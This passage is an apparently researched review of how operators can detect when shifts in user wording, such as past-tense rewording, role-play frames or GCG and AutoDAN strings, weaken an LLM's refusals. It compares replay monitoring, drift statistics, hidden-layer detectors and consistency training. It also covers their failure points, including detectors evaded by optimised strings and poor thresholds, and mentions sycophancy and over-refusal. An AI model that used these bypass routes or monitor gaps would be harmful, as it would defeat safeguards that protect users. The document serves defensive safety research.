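There is a sense in which a small shift must be fairly safe. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs. In the traffic example it is at most 0.0006, because only 600 requests in a million changed. If the model itself stays the same, then

|change in the average rate of unsafe replies| ≤ TV

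This follows from the worst case, in which every request that disappeared would have got a safe reply and every replacement gets an unsafe one, so each changed request adds one unsafe reply. In the example, that would be 600 extra unsafe replies, and the actual increase was 336.

The guarantee is much weaker for the harmful requests alone. If they make up a constant share *h* of the traffic, their success rate can rise by as much as TV/*h*, where TV is the total variation distance. With *h* at 0.002, a TV of 0.0006 allows a rise of 30 percentage points. In the example, the rate rose by 16.8 points. To guarantee a rise of no more than one point, TV would have to be below 0.00002, or 20 changed requests in a million.

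The average rate can therefore look reassuring when it shouldn't. It rose only from 0.002% to 0.0356% of all requests, but almost eighteen times as many people got harmful content.

A drift monitor measures a distance between embeddings, such as MMD, rather than total variation. Under total variation, "How did people bake bread?" and "How do people bake bread?" are different inputs, however similar they are. If every request changed from "do" to "did", the total variation distance could reach its maximum of 1 while the embeddings moved only slightly. A small MMD therefore doesn't imply a small total variation distance. A guarantee based on embeddings also requires an assumption about how much the model's behavior can differ between prompts that lie close together.

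### When neighbouring prompts get different treatment

The Wasserstein distance takes closeness into account. It is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the old inputs to turn them into the new ones. Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use a standard inequality that connects this distance, *W*, with a model's error:

|change in risk| ≤ *L* × *W*

Here the risk is the average of some loss, such as the probability of an unsafe reply. The Lipschitz constant *L* is the maximum rate at which that loss can change as an input moves through the embedding space. If *L* is small, nearby prompts must have similar losses, so a short distance guarantees a small change in risk.

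Refusal can change steeply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a harmful request and its past-tense version have a cosine similarity of 0.95. If both embeddings have length 1, the straight-line distance between them is

√(2 − 2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.316

If the chance of an unsafe reply rises from 1% to 57% over a distance of 0.316, *L* must be at least 0.56/0.316, or about 1.77. At a similarity of 0.98, the distance would be 0.2 and *L* would have to be at least 2.8. So the less a dangerous rewording moves the embedding, the weaker the guarantee becomes. If the encoder gave both versions the same embedding, no finite *L* would work.

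With *L* at 1.77, the Wasserstein distance must be below 0.001/1.77, or about 0.0006, to guarantee that the average rate rises by less than 0.001. The 600 reworded requests move the traffic by at most 0.0006 × 0.316, or 0.00019, so they are well within this limit. But this guarantee is poor for the service in the example, because a rise of 0.001 would add 1,000 unsafe replies to the original 20. To guarantee fewer than 20 extra unsafe replies in a million, the distance would have to be below about 0.00001.

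A monitor can't measure such distances reliably, because it has only samples of possible requests, not their full distribution. Anjidani and colleagues give an error bound that shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/*d*), where *n* is the number of samples and *d*, the number of dimensions, is at least 2. The following figures apply this bound without the constants that depend on the data.

| Dimensions | Error with a million samples | Samples for an error of 0.0006 |
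|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 2.8 million |
| 10 | 0.25 | about 10³² |
| 384 | 0.96 | about 10¹²³⁷ |

MiniLM-L6-v2, the encoder used to filter ParaGuard's paraphrases, produces embeddings with 384 dimensions. The table's estimates are too pessimistic for real text, which probably occupies far fewer dimensions than that. But even with ten effective dimensions and a million samples, the error would be about 400 times the distance the monitor has to resolve.

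Anjidani and colleagues also offer a version based on the MMD, whose sampling error shrinks as *n*^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions, so a few million samples might be enough to measure the distance. However, a different constant replaces *L*, and it also becomes large when a model treats neighbouring prompts very differently.

The operator doesn't know *L* either. Calculating it exactly is intractable, so Anjidani and colleagues estimate it from how steeply the loss changes around a set of held-out examples, using a high percentile such as the 99th. This is a sensible way to ignore outliers in image classification, but with refusals the outliers may be what matters. The steepest 1% of a million requests is 10,000, which could include all 2,000 harmful ones, and the estimate would then leave out how abruptly refusal fails. Their guarantee applies only if the estimate is at least as large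 as the true *L*.

*TRACE* nevertheless gives some support to distance measures. It addresses a different problem, which is whether a replacement model trained on new data will do worse on the old data. A score built from the size of the shift and the change in the model's outputs correlated strongly with the real change in performance, on both synthetic data and image benchmarks. But part of the score comes from comparing the two models' outputs, so the result doesn't show that input distance alone would have been enough.

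### The same distance, opposite effects

In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues separate the size of a shift from the harm it does. They study prior-fitted networks, which make predictions about tables of data from examples supplied along with each question, without retraining. Their formula applies to any fixed classifier:

loss of accuracy = average over the old inputs of (*r* − 1) × ℓ

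For each input, *r* is its frequency in the new data divided by its frequency in the old data, and ℓ is 1 if the model gets the input wrong and 0 otherwise. An input that the model handles correctly therefore contributes nothing, however much its frequency changes. A distance between distributions also counts changes in the frequency of those inputs.

The same reasoning works for refusals if ℓ becomes the probability of an unsafe reply. The ratio *r* doesn't exist for a wording that never occurred in the old traffic, but one can write the sum without it:

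change in unsafe rate = sum of (new share − old share) × probability of an unsafe reply

In the traffic example, the new wording adds 0.0006 × 0.57 and the loss of the old wording subtracts 0.0006 × 0.01. The total is 0.000336, or 336 extra unsafe replies per million. The change from bread to roast goose involves far larger shares, but each is multiplied by zero, so the total is zero.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two shifts of the same total variation distance. One moves inputs into the region where the classifier makes mistakes, so accuracy falls, while the other moves inputs out of it, so accuracy stays the same or improves.

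In the traffic example, if the 600 users went back to their original wording, unsafe replies would fall from 356 to 20. The total variation distance, the MMD, the Wasserstein distance and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic each have the same value in both directions. The same distance can therefore accompany 336 more unsafe replies or 336 fewer, so no threshold on it can separate the two cases.

Nguyen and colleagues also show that accuracy can change by at most twice the total variation distance. The factor of two is unnecessary for a rate between 0 and 1, because a shift moves an amount of probability equal to the total variation distance from some inputs to others, and this can change the rate by at most that amount. Both versions limit the size of the change but don't give its direction.

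They then tested detectors on 14 datasets. They classed a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points, which gave seven harmful and seven benign shifts. They set every detector to raise false alarms on 5% of unshifted batches. The MMD-based detector flagged at least 91% of the batches in six of the harmful datasets and 68% in the seventh, but it also flagged practically every batch in five of the seven benign datasets. In one of those five, a set of census records for predicting income, the shift had raised the model's accuracy by 9.4 points.

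Some of the benign shifts were close to the cut-off, so some of these alarms were reasonable. For example, accuracy fell by 4.4 points on a bank marketing dataset. But an operator who saw only the alarms could not have told that dataset apart from the one where accuracy improved.

Nguyen and colleagues' detector did better, flagging no batches of the census records, but it still flagged at least 92% of the batches in two of the benign datasets. They regard this as a realistic limit for any monitor that uses a model's internal features without labels for the new data, because such a monitor responds to changes among inputs that the model handles correctly.

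### How well distances predict lost accuracy

Distance could still be a useful warning in practice, because large shifts might usually be more harmful than small ones. Several studies have found this pattern.

*Domain Divergences* (2020) compared 12 measures across 130 cases in which a model for tagging parts of speech, recognising names or judging sentiment moved to a new kind of text. Measures based on modern word embeddings were the best indicators of lost performance, but older ones based on word frequencies were still reliable. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) tested a program that controls traffic lights. As the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between its training traffic and the new traffic grew, fewer vehicles got through, even when the total number stayed the same.

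*Anticipating the Optimism Gap* (2026), a study of radio-signal detectors, shows why distance can work in such cases. The researchers weakened the signal features that the detectors used, in steps from mild to severe. In 42 of 52 trends, performance fell as the shift became more severe, with an average rank correlation of 0.50. The paper calls the general direction unsurprising, because weakening the features a detector uses must make it less accurate. The study tested only one kind of shift, which varied only in strength and affected features the detectors needed.

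User language changes in different ways, so comparisons between different kinds of shift are more relevant to refusal. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) tried to predict the accuracy of image classifiers without labels. They learned the relationship between distance and accuracy from artificial distortions, then applied it to natural shifts, such as replacing photographs with sketches. The distances helped predict accuracy under other artificial distortions, but neither the MMD nor the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of two samples, gave reliable predictions for the natural shifts. The classifier's average confidence was a better estimate of its accuracy.

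People can also misjudge a shift's danger from its appearance. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) tested a digit classifier on images distorted in several ways, including motion blur, zigzag lines and a change in the digit's position. Moving the digit arguably looks the least damaging to a person, but it was the only distortion that consistently harmed this classifier.

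Results for text are just as uneven. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) reports correlations between lost performance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. For fine-tuned models, the correlation under one of the paper's two measures of loss was 0.73 in sentiment analysis but only 0.02 in question answering. Even at 0.73, the divergence accounts for only about half of the variation in lost performance.

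A smaller shift sometimes comes with a larger loss of accuracy. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) examined programs that try to recognise AI-written text. It measured how far the text of various language models lay from the ChatGPT text used for training, using three distances between embeddings, including a version of the Wasserstein distance. All three correlated negatively with the loss of accuracy, meaning that the detectors tended to lose more accuracy on text closer to the training text.

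How well a distance tracks performance also depends on its formula. In *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024), researchers compared sets of medical images and replaced the Fréchet distance with the MMD while keeping the same features. The MMD's correlation with performance was close to zero or in the wrong direction for all but one task. The researchers suspect that the MMD's kernel needed more tuning, so the result may not apply to every use of the MMD. Still, an operator can't assume a distance will be informative just because another distance on the same data is.

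The most relevant evidence for monitoring comes from real chatbot users. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used English prompts from WildChat to create 192 cases in which a model was tested on prompts from a later period, a different group of users or a different place than its training prompts. They compared its replies with those of a model trained on prompts that matched the test, and GPT-4o chose the better reply. Over time, the distance between training and test prompts grew, and the first model did increasingly worse than the matched one.

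On average, the mismatched model lost 73% of the comparisons. The paper describes this as a large performance drop, but the 73% is only how often the model lost. Two equally good models would each lose almost half their comparisons if there were few ties, and a model that is only slightly worse each time can lose most of them.

These results give operators a good reason to watch for drift if they want to keep a model helpful, but they are weaker evidence about refusal. GPT-4o compared the general quality of the replies, and Seegmiller and Preum didn't measure whether the models became more willing to answer harmful requests. Any two quantities that both increase over time will be correlated, so the trend alone doesn't show that operators can use the distance to identify harmful changes.

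Most of these studies also compare whole datasets, in which all the new inputs come from the new source, so no unchanged inputs dilute the signal. In the traffic example, the unchanged requests would make the MMD about 1,700 times smaller than the MMD between the old and new wordings alone. Even a distance that tracked harm well on whole datasets could therefore miss the 600 requests.

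## What separates dangerous shifts from harmless ones better than distance?

Rewriting known harmful requests in the new wording and checking the model's replies should separate dangerous shifts from harmless ones better than distance does, because it directly tests whether the model still refuses. A monitor built on this idea caught about 96% of successful jailbreaks in one collection while flagging 1% of harmless prompts. In a separate evaluation, detectors that read a model's hidden layers did much worse at the same false-alarm rate. But the evidence for all these methods comes from jailbreaks, toxic comments and similar tests, and none of it isolates a change of tense.

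| Approach | What it observes | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying harmful requests | The model's replies to test requests in a new wording | Extra model calls, and a judge for the replies | Wordings that the test doesn't reproduce |
| Watching drift where harm occurs | Harmful inputs, and a classifier's scores and errors | Human labels for some of the signals | Harm that neither the labels nor the classifier picks up |
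| Reading hidden layers | The model's internal activity on each prompt | Access to the model's weights, and false alarms | Requests that don't produce a recognisable signal |
| Consistency training | Nothing, since it changes the model instead | Training, and sometimes lost ability | Requests that the model answers even in plain wording |

### Trying a suspect prompt on known harmful requests

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, studied jailbreaks that work as a reusable frame, such as a page of role-play with a gap for any harmful request. Their method, active monitoring, tests what the frame does:

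1. A moderation program checks the model's reply to a user's prompt. If the reply seems harmless, the monitor stops there.
2. GPT-4o mini separates the frame from the request inside it, which it does correctly 95% of the time.
3. The monitor puts ten stored harmful requests into the frame, one at a time, and sends them to Mistral 7B. This small open model normally refuses all ten.
4. The moderation program sorts the new replies by type of harm. Each stored request concerns a different type, and the monitor flags the frame if the replies cover at least five.

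Counting types of harm prevents a frame from scoring high when the model ignores the stored requests and keeps answering the user's original one. All ten replies may then be harmful, but they will be of the same type, so the frame scores only 1.

The test data contain 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries from ten months of 2023. The benign queries came from real chatbot users, but about 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated. Piet and colleagues took 76 frames from a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks, drew ten a day, favoring popular or rising ones, and added a harmful request to each. The data therefore reflect how the popularity of known jailbreaks changed better than they represent everything users try.

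Even so, a classifier trained only on the first month of labelled prompts missed more jailbreaks over the next nine months. The share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, with false alarms held at 0.1%.

Retraining the classifier every week on its own verdicts reduced the average miss rate over the whole period from 4.2% to 0.3%, without new human labels. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, but it also required enough human labels at the start. With one week of labels instead of a month, the retrained classifier missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate, slightly more than the 2.0% missed without retraining.

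Active monitoring needs no training. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply and 18.5% of all attempts. These figures imply that the moderation program found no harm in the replies to about 15% of attempts, so those attempts never got past the first step. Some of those jailbreaks had failed, but others worked well when Piet and colleagues tried them with different requests. The moderation program also decided which replies counted as harmful for the 4.1% figure, so that figure leaves out any harmful replies the program overlooked.

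On the main collection, the retrained classifier did better than active monitoring, missing only 0.2% at the same false-alarm rate. Active monitoring did better on unfamiliar attacks. It caught 79% of successful prompts with GCG strings and 51% of those from AutoDAN, a program that evolves jailbreak text, while the retrained classifier caught 14% and 10%. Replay tests what a prompt can do, so it doesn't depend, as the classifier does, on the prompt resembling earlier jailbreaks.

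The replay is useful even to an operator who already checks every reply for harm, because it shows whether the same frame would also work for other people with other requests. A single reply flagged as harmful could be a one-off lapse or an error by the moderation program.

The false alarms would still be a burden. If active monitoring performed as well on the earlier example of a million requests, it would catch about 341 of the 356 unsafe replies but raise nearly 10,000 false alarms, or 29 for each unsafe reply caught. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible new threats for human analysts, which seems right.

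### Running the safety test in current wordings

Active monitoring needs a frame separable from the request, and a change of tense doesn't provide one. GPT-4o mini might extract "How did people ___?" as the frame, but filling the blank with a complete instruction would produce nonsense.

An operator could solve this by copying the form of recent prompts instead of their text:

1. Draw a random sample of recent prompts.
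2. Have a language model describe the form of each without its subject, such as "a question about the past" or "a request for a poem".
3. Rewrite a fixed set of harmful test requests in each form, and check that they still ask for the same thing.
4. Send them to the deployed model with its current system prompt.
5. Compare the attack success rate with the rate for the canonical prompts, and with last month's results.

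Piet and colleagues didn't test this extension, but it avoids the main weaknesses of distance. The operator supplies the harmful requests, so ordinary traffic can't dilute the result. If a cooking assistant's users switch from asking about bread to asking about roast goose, the test raises no alarm unless the model has also started answering harmful requests. Because the test uses the deployed model and system prompt, it can also detect the effects of a model upgrade or a change of assigned role, which a monitor of users' messages would miss.

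If 1% of ordinary prompts are questions about the past, a sample of 300 will contain at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). One such question is enough to add the past tense to the test, so the sample doesn't need to include any harmful requests.

A tester can then find large failures with few requests. At GPT-4o's 57% success rate for a single past-tense attempt, ten test requests would almost certainly produce at least one unsafe reply (1 − 0.43¹⁰ is above 99.9%). Detecting small changes in the attack success rate takes many more requests, roughly 400 in each wording for an 80% chance of telling a 4% rate from a 1% rate.

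The test has gaps too. Testing only a handful of wordings misses some of a model's failures, as the experiment with five wordings showed, and rewriting a request can soften it until it's no longer harmful. The result doesn't show how many real users make harmful requests in a dangerous wording, so it measures the model's weakness rather than the current amount of harm.

### Watching drift where harm occurs

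Distance would suffer less from dilution if a monitor measured it only among harmful inputs. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *DriftGuard*, with a classifier that labels online comments as toxic or not. Their system compares a recent batch of comments with a reference batch and retrains the classifier if any of seven statistics passes its threshold.

One statistic measures overall drift as the Jensen–Shannon distance between the short strings of characters in each batch. Two others track attacks on people's identity, such as their religion or ethnicity. The rest track the classifier's uncertainty, how toxic it rates the comments, and how many toxic comments it misses.

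The researchers tested the system on a gradual change and an abrupt one. For the gradual change, they trained the classifier on older comments from the Civil Comments collection and tested it on comments from 2017. For the abrupt change, they trained it on another collection and tested it on DynaHate, which contains hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers.

| Change in | Needs labelled comments? | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
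|---|---|---|---|
| Overall text | No | 0.078, quiet | 0.280, quiet |
| Rate of identity attacks | Yes | +0.033, alarm | Not available |
| Average identity-attack score | Yes | +0.031, alarm | Not available |
| Classifier's uncertainty | No | +0.007, quiet | +0.219, alarm |
| Average predicted toxicity | No | −0.001, quiet | +0.141, alarm |
| Share predicted toxic | No | −0.001, quiet | +0.165, alarm |
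| Share toxic but missed | Yes | +0.012, alarm | +0.131, alarm |

Xin and colleagues conclude that overall drift alone can miss changes that matter for safety, and the Civil Comments result supports this. But the three statistics that raised an alarm there all depended on labels, and none of the four that an operator could compute without labels raised one. In live use, where labels arrive late or never, DriftGuard might therefore have missed this shift too. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest using delayed reviews or weaker signs of risk instead.

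The DynaHate result is more encouraging, because three label-free statistics about the classifier raised alarms. The overall monitor raised no alarm, but that matters less in this test, because lowering its threshold from 0.30 to 0.25 would have caught the shift.

The paper gives no false-alarm rate for any of the monitors, and some thresholds look low. The alarm threshold for missed toxic comments was a rise of 0.005. Even if the classifier missed toxic comments at a constant rate of 7% of all comments, the measured rate would rise by more than 0.005 from one random batch of 6,500 to the next about one time in eight. The measured rise of 0.012 is probably real, but an operator would need a higher threshold or larger batches to limit false alarms.

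After an alarm, DriftGuard retrains the classifier on 800 recent comments, chosen mainly because the classifier is likely to misjudge them. The share of toxic comments the classifier caught rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on Civil Comments and from 71.1% to 85.2% on DynaHate. Retraining on 800 random comments, half of them toxic, gave 85.0% and 81.7%.

That comparison favours careful selection, but it's unclear how much the selection helped. All three methods were supposed to use the same test comments from Civil Comments, yet the paper's figures for random selection imply that a third of those comments were toxic, while its figures for the other two methods imply half.

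An equivalent monitor for a model that refuses harmful requests would track requests about dangerous subjects and the safety classifier's uncertainty about them. If the classifier failed to recognise past-tense requests, as OpenAI's filters for the o1 models mostly did, a dangerous rewording might show up on the monitor as a fall in harmful requests.

### Reading the model's hidden layers

Zhao and colleagues found that a model's hidden layers sometimes carry a signal that a request is harmful even when the model answers it. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for where refusal takes shape as a model reads a request. They wrote pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, that differed in only one word. They then copied the activity at one token, across three neighbouring layers, from the harmful prompt into the harmless one and checked whether the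 model refused.

Across 40 pairs, the copying caused refusals most often in the middle layers, at the tokens just after the harmful word. The effect weakened and moved into deeper layers as the text went on. Hu and colleagues call this pattern the refusal trajectory. They argue that a detector that reads only the final token misses the strongest part of the pattern.

Their detector, SALO, is a small neural network that reads the activity at every token over a range of layers and keeps the strongest matches to patterns it has learned. They trained it on about 5,500 prompts, after removing those marked as jailbreaks. When they averaged over all positions instead of keeping the strongest matches, detection of AutoDAN prompts on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 100% to zero.

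On three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, SALO detected 85% to 97% of GCG prompts and at least 98.8% of AutoDAN prompts. When the attacker optimised the GCG strings to evade SALO, it still detected 84.3% of them. Most of the strings that evaded detection also garbled the request, so only 7% of the attacks produced harmful content.

The GCG results arise partly because the string comes after the request and leaves the earlier part of the trajectory intact. A change of tense alters the request itself, so it can change that earlier part too.

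All these detection rates come with a 10% false-alarm rate on XSTest, whose harmless prompts sound dangerous. Hu and colleagues expect far fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts, which is plausible, but they didn't measure the rate on real traffic. If it were 10% there too, an operator would have to review about 100,000 of every million harmless requests.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four internal detectors other than SALO under more realistic conditions. They also tested perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. The tests covered four open chat models and twelve families of jailbreak. They set the thresholds on prompts from real users and measured false alarms on other real prompts.

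The table gives the range of results over the four models. A ROC-AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Detector | What it uses | ROC-AUC | Attacks detected, 5% false alarms | Attacks detected, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A simple classifier on one hidden layer | 88–95% | 40–71% | 19–42% |
| MTK | Nearby reference prompts, layer by layer | 91–96% | 55–74% | 13–37% |
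| GradSafe | Gradients, which show how training on a prompt would change the model | 79–95% | 35–70% | 18–22% |
| HiddenDetect | Signs of refusal in several layers | 59–93% | 9–53% | 1–27% |
| Perplexity | The text alone | 52–60% | 12–25% | 9–17% |

The detection rates are averages over the twelve families, and the false-alarm rates are targets that the detectors met only approximately. Tehabsim and colleagues warn against ranking the detectors by these results, because they had to adapt two of the detectors to some models.

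A detector can have a high ROC-AUC and still be useless at a strict threshold. Suppose every attack scores higher than 95% of harmless prompts but lower than the remaining 5%. The ROC-AUC is 95%, but a threshold that allows only 1% false alarms would catch no attacks. On Llama 3, MTK had a ROC-AUC of 92% for a family of jailbreaks called SAA but detected only 0.2% of them with a 5% false-alarm target. Perplexity detected all of them, even with a 1% target, because their odd strings of characters make the text unpredictable.

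A detector's false-alarm and detection rates also depend on the prompts used to set its threshold. MTK's threshold was set on 200 curated instructions with a target false-alarm rate of 5%, but it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts. Thresholds set on real prompts controlled false alarms much better but usually detected fewer attacks. On Llama 2, for example, the linear probe's average detection rate fell from 95% to 71%.

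MTK also depends heavily on its reference prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of its 1,600 reference prompts with examples resembling SAA, detection of SAA on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change also lowered detection of SAA, and the average for the other families fell from 47% to 10%. An operator who adds examples of the latest attack may therefore weaken protection against older ones without noticing.

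These results don't rule out better internal detectors, but they are a good reason to ask for SALO's detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate on real traffic before relying on it.

### Teaching the model to ignore the wording

Models often handle the plain version of a request correctly, and consistency training makes use of this. The developer pairs the plain prompt with a version that contains something the model should ignore, then trains the model to treat the second prompt like the first. The model's own behaviour on the plain prompt serves as the example, so nobody has to write a new reply.

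Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two ways of doing this. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) records the model's reply to the plain prompt and fine-tunes the model to give that reply to the altered one. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the hidden layers instead. It reduces the average of

‖**h**(altered prompt) − **h**₀(plain prompt)‖²

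where **h** is the activity of the model in training and **h**₀ is the activity of the original model. The average covers all layers and the tokens that both prompts share at the end.

They first tested the idea behind ACT without training, on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. When they copied Gemma 2 2B's internal activity on a plain question into its processing of the same question with a wrong suggestion added, the model resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. In the training experiments, BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally, but BCT reduced jailbreaks more.

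BCT also looks more suitable than ACT for changes of wording, because it doesn't require the two prompts to share any words. "How do people bake bread?" and "How did people bake bread?" share their last three words, which would give ACT something to compare. But if a user turns the whole request into a poem, the two prompts may share only the closing tokens of the chat template.

BCT trains on replies recorded in advance, and Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this encourages memorisation. In their version, OPCT, the model in training answers the altered prompt itself. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each token of that answer as if it were replying to the plain prompt. The score is

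δ = log(probability given by the model in training) − log(probability given by the frozen copy)

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.80 to a word that begins a harmful answer, while the copy, which has only the plain request, gives it 0.01. Then δ is log 80, or about 4.4, and the training pushes the model away from that word. If both probabilities are equal, δ is zero and the word causes no change.

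The researchers trained three small open models on 100 harmful requests, each paired with a jailbreak version that used a frame such as role-play, and tested them on 100 other requests. The jailbreaks succeeded on 32% to 38% of the test requests before training, and afterwards on at most 1% with OPCT and 4% with BCT.

Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. On average, these attackers succeeded on 97% of requests to the original models, but on almost none after OPCT. The results for BCT are less clear because the main results give an average attack success rate of about 5%, while the abstract says that BCT stopped 87% of attacks, which would imply a rate of 13%.

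Training sometimes severely reduced the model's abilities. After BCT on jailbreaks, the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, fell to single digits on all three tests, which covered science, maths and following instructions. The paper reports that OPCT preserved "substantial capability" in the same setting, which suggests that the model still lost some. In training against sycophancy, fine-tuning on recorded replies lowered the same model's scores by 15 to 35 percentage points, while OPCT kept them within about seven points of the original.

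BCT also caused much more over-refusal than OPCT on gpt-oss-20b. The three OPCT runs on jailbreaks took about 16 hours of training, compared with about 20 minutes for BCT, but 16 hours is still modest for a developer.

### Tense, style and persona

None of these methods has faced the full set of changes that weaken refusal. The table shows how close their tests came.

| Method | Past tense | Everyday style | Persona |
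|---|---|---|---|
| Active monitoring | Not tested here | Not tested here | Role-play jailbreaks in the data, but no separate rate |
| DriftGuard | Not tested here | Not tested here | Not tested here |
| Detectors in *Beyond AUROC* | Not tested here | Persuasive paraphrases only | No separate rate |
| SALO | Not tested here | Not tested here | No separate rate |
| OPCT | Not tested here | Not tested here | Role-play among the jailbreaks, at most 1% success after training |

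The persuasive paraphrases are the closest to ordinary rewording because they contain no strange strings or long templates. There were only 100 of them, and with a target of 5% false alarms, MTK detected between 41 and 60, depending on the model. It would have to detect considerably more to warn reliably of everyday rewording.

Hidden-layer detectors would catch past-tense requests only if the harm signal remains after the rewording. Consistency training instead requires the model to refuse the plain request. GPT-4o refused nearly all of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's direct requests, so its refusals could have served as good training examples. In Said and Sani's tests, newer models gave unsafe replies to more than half of the direct requests, so training them to be consistent would have taught them to answer many of the past-tense versions too.

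Style raises another difficulty, because users often want the wording to affect the reply. Someone who asks for a poem about bread should get a poem rather than a plain answer. A developer could still train the model to refuse harmful requests in every style, but would have to let its replies to harmless requests vary with the style.

The same is true of personas. A role-play frame shouldn't change how a model responds to a harmful request, but a nurse's explanation of why she is asking about a drug should be taken into account. Even a change of tense can matter, since a question about how governments once spread propaganda may deserve an answer when a request for new propaganda doesn't. Training a model to ignore all differences in wording would also stop it from making these distinctions.

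Researchers could run a fairly simple first comparison on the past tense by giving each method Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 100 requests in both tenses, mixed with real users' harmless questions about the past. The harmless questions are essential because, without them, a detector that flagged every question about history would get a perfect score.
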